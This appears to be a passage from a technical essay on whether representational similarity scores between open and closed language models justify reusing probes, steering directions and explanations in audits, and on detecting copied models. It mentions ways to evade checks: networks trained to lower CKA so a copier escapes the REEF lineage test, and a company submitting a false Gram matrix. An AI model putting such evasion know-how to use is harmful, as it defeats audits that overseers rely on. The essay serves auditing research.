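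A hidden system prompt adds to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues changed a fixed model's similarity to vision and audio models just by changing an instruction. The intended effect appeared only when the model generated text, so the prompt may matter most for models that reason at length before answering.

#### Why the steps don't simply add up

Even if each step held, similarity could be lost along the way. Suppose the open model has a CKA of 0.78 with the closed company's base model, and that base model has a CKA of 0.82 with its deployed version. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, so if $r$ and $s$ are the two known scores, the CKA between the open and deployed models must lie in the range

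$$rs\pm\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

That range runs from 0.28 to nearly 1. For the low end to be correct, post-training would have to undo much of what the open model and the closed base model share. This may be unlikely, but it is consistent with the two scores.

### What a developer's comparison would have to show

A developer can test each step separately because it has both the base model and the deployed one. It should compare each score with the range of scores among open models on the same inputs.

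| Comparison | What a score within the open models' range would support |
|---|---|
| Closed base model and open base models | Size and undisclosed data haven't made the closed model unusual |
| Closed base model and deployed model | Post-training has changed the geometry no more than it does in open models |
| Deployed model and open chat models | The deployed model resembles open models as much as they resemble each other |

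For example, if open chat models have calibrated CKA scores of 0.50 to 0.70 with one another, a score of 0.60 between the deployed closed model and the open ones would support the inference. A score of 0.30 would make the closed model an outlier, even if that score were far above chance. If the closed base model scored within the range but the deployed model did not, post-training would be the likely cause.

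The developer should choose the layers in advance, for the reason Shi and colleagues give. It should report neighbor overlap for several neighborhood sizes, expressed as percentages of the stimulus set, because two models can match well at 20 percent but poorly at 0.5 percent. It should also include requests that post-training was meant to affect, and score them separately from ordinary text.

Testing whether closed models converge on open ones as they become more capable requires more than one closed model. The developer could compare several sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, and release only their order from smallest to largest. With four sizes, similarity would rise at every step by chance one time in 24, so a convincing test would need more sizes or several families.

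## Whether similar representations let findings carry over

Suppose a developer's comparison puts its deployed model well within the open models' range. An auditor who has studied one of those open models may then want to reuse the results on the deployed model. These could include a probe that detects harmful requests, an explanation of how the model reaches an answer, or a steering direction, which is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior.

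### What a perfect match would guarantee

Let $X_A$ hold the open model's activations and $X_B$ the closed model's, and suppose a rotation $Q$ takes one exactly to the other, so that $X_A = X_BQ$. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a list of weights $w$, and

$$X_A w = X_B(Qw)$$

A probe with weights $Qw$ therefore gives the same outputs on the closed model as the original probe does on the open one. This holds whatever the probe detects, but only for the inputs used in the comparison.

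Experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) fit this argument. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that two models had an accuracy ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. But models with low similarity often had high accuracy ratios too, so a probe is still worth trying when the similarity score is low.

Real scores are below 1, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the score drops. If the best rotation leaves 5 percent of the open model's variation unmatched, a direction that carries 2 percent of that variation could be missing from the closed model. A probe for that direction would then fail on the closed model, even though the overall match is high.

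Even if two models' representations match perfectly at one layer, an explanation of one model may not hold for the other. An explanation covers how earlier layers produce the activations and how later layers use them, and comparing activations at one layer doesn't measure either.

### The same geometry from different features

Suppose two models each have a single relevant direction. Model A's activation along its direction is 1 if a request has harmful intent and −1 otherwise. Model B's is 1 if the request mentions a gun and −1 otherwise.

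| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How can I smuggle a gun onto a plane? | 1 | 1 |
| How can I poison my neighbor's dog? | 1 | −1 |
| Which museum has the oldest gun? | −1 | 1 |
| Which museum has the oldest clock? | −1 | −1 |

If the stimulus set contains only requests like the first and last, the two models have identical Gram matrices and a CKA of 1. A map fitted on those requests would transfer A's harmful-intent probe to B without error. On all four requests, CKA is 0 and RSA is −0.5, and the transferred probe misses the poisoning request and flags the one about the museum's gun. Adding more requests like the first and last would make the original score more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem.

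Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced the same effect in trained image networks. They trained one network on ordinary photographs from ten categories and another on the same photographs with one pixel altered, at a position that indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, so it classified altered images perfectly but did little better than guessing on ordinary ones.

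The researchers had arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the first network. The RSA score between the two networks was low on ordinary images, but on altered images it was about as high as between two normally trained networks. Networks trained with other arrangements of the pixels scored much lower even on altered images.

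They then repeated the experiment with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, using a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the geometry of those recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

These cases are contrived, because the researchers had to know the target geometry before placing the pixels. Dujmović and colleagues reply that ordinary data can produce a similar arrangement because categories are nested. Dogs resemble cats more than airplanes in shape, color and texture, so a network that uses shape and one that uses texture may arrange the categories alike. In text, harmful requests may likewise differ from harmless ones in topic, vocabulary and length as well as intent, and a model could separate them by any of these.

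A high similarity score also doesn't always mean that two networks learned the same task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained many small networks to output two features of varying difficulty. Pairs trained on the same two features should have had the highest RSA scores, but biases in how strongly the networks represented each feature distorted this pattern.

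### The same function with different geometry

Representations can also differ in geometry while the next layer computes the same outputs from them. In toy model A from the beginning, the next layer computes the first entry minus the second. We can add a third entry that is 10 for the dog sentence and 0 for the other two, and give it a weight of 0 in the next layer. The outputs are still 1, −1 and −3, but the dog sentence is now 10.1 from the cat sentence, about twice as far as the cat sentence is from the one about interest rates.

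Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom of this kind exists in two-layer linear networks. Many pairs of weight matrices solve a task equally well, and among most of them the hidden geometry can take almost any form. As an example, they chose a solution whose hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. They also reshaped the activations of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted labels on the training set. Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden activations and compute different things from them in the next layer.

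In the linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. The solutions most robust to weight noise have hidden activations and output weights that are as small as possible overall, and all such solutions have the same Gram matrix for a given task. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures, including training methods that favor small weights, could explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations.

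Two models trained under similar pressures may well have similar representations because they solve the same task, but an auditor can't tell from the similarity score whether those pressures were present. In simulations where the weights drifted among equally good solutions, RSA scores between the unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. These simulations used two-layer linear networks, which are very different from large language models, so whether findings carry over between language models has to be tested by experiment.

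### Moving probes and classifiers between models

Usama and Chang tested whether a probe trained on one language model works on another. They gave 14 open models from eight families 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of math, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded each model's activation at the last input token. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used the probe to predict another model's correctness.

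The transferred probes were right 66 percent of the time. Always guessing each model's more common outcome would be right 62.9 percent of the time, so the gain is about three points. Some of that gain may come from recognizing the benchmark, since a probe that can distinguish math problems from science questions can use any difference in difficulty between them. The paper doesn't explain how a probe trained on activations of one width was applied to a model of another width.

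The study covers 91 pairs of models but doesn't report whether pairs with higher CKA had better probe transfer. Its other results suggest that CKA is a poor guide to whether two models will both solve a problem. Averaged over pairs, CKA was higher on the 201 problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on the 224 that at least ten solved (0.830). It was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906).

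The gap between hard and easy problems varies by subject:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | 0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.084 |
| Everyday situations | 0.007 |
| Math | −0.122 |

These four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for the pooled problems, so the mix of benchmarks in each group probably explains part of the pooled gap.

A probe can also carry over without explaining much about how either model works. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that predicted correctness from a model's activations, only 1.5 percent of answers changed on the five problems that every model solved, and 5.5 percent changed on a larger set. The models evidently hold information about their own correctness that they hardly use when answering, or that they also store elsewhere.

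Reuse was more successful in Gorbett and Jana's experiment on embedding services, where classifiers usually lost only a few points of accuracy on vectors mapped from another model. This is good evidence that reusing a simple topic or sentiment classifier can work when an auditor has examples of the task to fit the map on.

Harder distinctions carried over less well. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of a classifier built on Cohere vectors fell from 65.0 to 56.8 percent when it was given mapped Google vectors. Confidence was also less stable than accuracy. The researchers used each classifier's confidence to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After mapping, the score fell from 0.921 to 0.766 for one pair of models and rose from 0.738 to 0.916 for another. An auditor who moves a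 probe to a new model therefore has to reset its threshold.

### Writing text through another model's output layer

In a more demanding test, Gorbett and Jana fitted a linear map from one open chat model's final activations to another's, using 4,000 examples. They ran a prompt through the first model, converted its final activation with the map, and used the second model's output layer to select the next token. They repeated this for every token of the reply.

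Some of the 34 pairs wrote coherent text. Two language models graded the replies from 1 to 10, and the 11 best pairs averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, compared with about 6.5 to 7.1 for most of the larger models working alone. Human graders gave good pairs 3.0 out of 5 and good single models 4.5. The map used no information about the second model's other layers, so these results show a striking degree of compatibility between separately trained networks.

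Gorbett and Jana didn't test whether CKA predicted which pairs of models would succeed. The best predictor they found was how often the two tokenizers split text the same way, which had a correlation of 0.898 with the quality of the generated text across 23 pairs of larger models. Model size also mattered. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B split text identically, but text generated by running the small model through the large one's output layer scored only 1.83.

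CKA gives a pair of models the same score in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted all of the results. Going from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B produced text that scored 4.13, while the reverse produced text that scored 1.86. Neighbor overlap, RSA and tokenizer agreement are also symmetric. Linear predictivity can differ by direction, so it would be a better candidate for predicting these results.

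The test also doesn't show that an explanation of one model's reasoning would hold for the other. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate through Llama-3-8B's output layer as through its own (about 70 percent), while Llama by itself got only 58 percent right. Qwen had already computed the answer, and Llama's output layer only converted it into text.

### Putting one model's activations into another

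Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert middle-layer activations from one open model to another, and tested it on 20 new questions. For the three pairs among Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the converted activation was closest to the receiving model's own activation for the same question 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. From Qwen to FLAN-T5, an older model with a different design, the rate was 5 percent, the same as chance.

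He then replaced an activation in the middle of the receiving model with the converted one and had the model write 25 tokens after the prompt "Answer:". A trial succeeded if the resulting text, fed back into the receiving model, was closer to the original question than to the other 19. As a control, he inserted the activation for a different question.

| Pair | CKA in middle layers | Correct match after conversion | Success after insertion | Control |
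|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Phi | 0.16 to 0.42 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen to Mistral | 0.16 to 0.42 | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi to Mistral | 0.16 to 0.42 | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen to FLAN-T5 | 0.013 to 0.015 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The CKA range in the first three rows is for all three pairs combined. CKA, unlike neighbor overlap, separated the pairs that could be matched from the one that couldn't. Neither CKA nor the success of the conversion predicted which pair would pass the insertion test.

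Even the one success is fragile, with 7 of 30 trials succeeding and a corrected p-value of 0.047. The trials were three runs each of ten questions, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions, but the significance test treats every trial as independent. The text was usually related to the inserted question but didn't answer it. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of a triangle's area. Mistral's failure may also be due to the choice of layer or to differences in training and compression. AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the paper under the author's direction, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

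Steering with single words has worked better, as when Murphy and Brostow transferred word directions between models. But they tested the directions inside the receiving model. Their success is a reason to try a steering direction on the closed model, and the evidence that it works there has to come from that trial.

### Which layers are more likely to transfer

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that explanations of how models process their input should generalize, while explanations of later reasoning probably won't. Gorbett and Jana reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models are compatible only in their last one or two layers.

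Neither conclusion is secure. Usama and Chang infer from CKA that explanations transfer, but they don't move an explanation from one model to another. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Gorbett and Jana's output-layer test can't show whether middle layers match.

The two sets of results can also both be right. Stretching some directions of a layer's activations lowers CKA, but a linear map can undo the stretching. A linear map could therefore transfer information well between two models' last layers even if their CKA is low. An auditor shouldn't choose a layer for transfer by its CKA alone.

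### Testing whether one model comes from another

A high score can also help a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning and renaming the company's model. The company only needs to show that the two models share an origin, not that they compute things in the same way. REEF, a 2024 method, runs the same texts through the original and the suspect and compares their activations using CKA. Because CKA ignores rotation, rotating a copied model's activations would not defeat REEF, although it would defeat a test that compares columns.

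REEF requires the suspect model's activations, or at least its Gram matrix for the chosen texts. The developer of a closed model can test an open suspect without anyone's help, because it has its own model and can download the other. Testing whether a closed model came from an open one requires the suspected company's cooperation, and a company that has copied a model has an incentive to submit a matrix from a different one.

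In the later test on 34 models, CKA ranked the wrong parent first 32 percent of the time, so it is less reliable than REEF's published scores suggest. This figure isn't the rate of false accusations, because a ranking always puts some model first, even when the true parent isn't on the list.

A fixed similarity threshold won't solve this. Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers of their 14 models, and only 10 of the 91 pairs belong to the same family. Even if those 10 pairs all scored 1, the other 81 would average about 0.94, which is higher than the 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version in the later lineage test. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the texts and layers differed, but a threshold low enough to catch the Qwen pair could lead to false accusations against many developers.

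Davari and colleagues trained networks to lower their CKA with little effect on behavior, and a copier could do the same to evade REEF. REEF also can't be expected to detect a model trained only on another model's answers, since a model can closely imitate outputs without having similar activations.

A fairer test would compare the suspect model's score with scores for known descendants of the original and for independently trained models of the same design, using the same texts and layers. The company making the accusation should choose the texts, layers and threshold before it sees the suspect model's score. Training records or matching weights would be stronger evidence than CKA, if a court or regulator can obtain them.

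### The evidence that each claim requires

| Claim | Evidence | Access to the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The models have similar geometry on these inputs | A calibrated score above those for word counts and an untrained model | Gram matrix |
| The similarity isn't due to a particular confound | A similar score on new inputs that separate the confound from the feature of interest | Gram matrix for the new inputs |
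| A probe carries over | Accuracy on new labeled inputs, compared with simple guessing and with a probe trained on the closed model itself | Gram matrix for the labeled inputs |
| A steering direction carries over | The intended change in behavior, compared with the effect of unrelated directions of the same length | Ability to change activations |
| One model comes from the other | A score that known relatives reach and independent models of the same design don't | Gram matrix, with proof of which model produced it |
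| The models use the same mechanism | Matching effects when someone changes corresponding parts of both models, on inputs where rival explanations predict different results | Ability to read and change activations |

An auditor can test a probe without the closed model's raw activations. The auditor factors the closed model's Gram matrix into coordinates, uses half of the inputs to fit a map from those coordinates to the open model's activations, and applies the open model's probe to the mapped coordinates of the other half. The labeled inputs should include cases like the poisoning request and the museum's gun, because a probe for the wrong feature will fail on them.

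Even high similarity scores can't establish that two models share a mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* points out that standard alignment measures can't distinguish networks that share circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same. To test whether two models refuse requests in the same way, the developer could remove the harmful-intent direction from both and see whether they start answering the same requests. If they do, both models use that direction to decide whether to refuse. Testing whether they also compute the direction in the same way would require further experiments on the layers before it.
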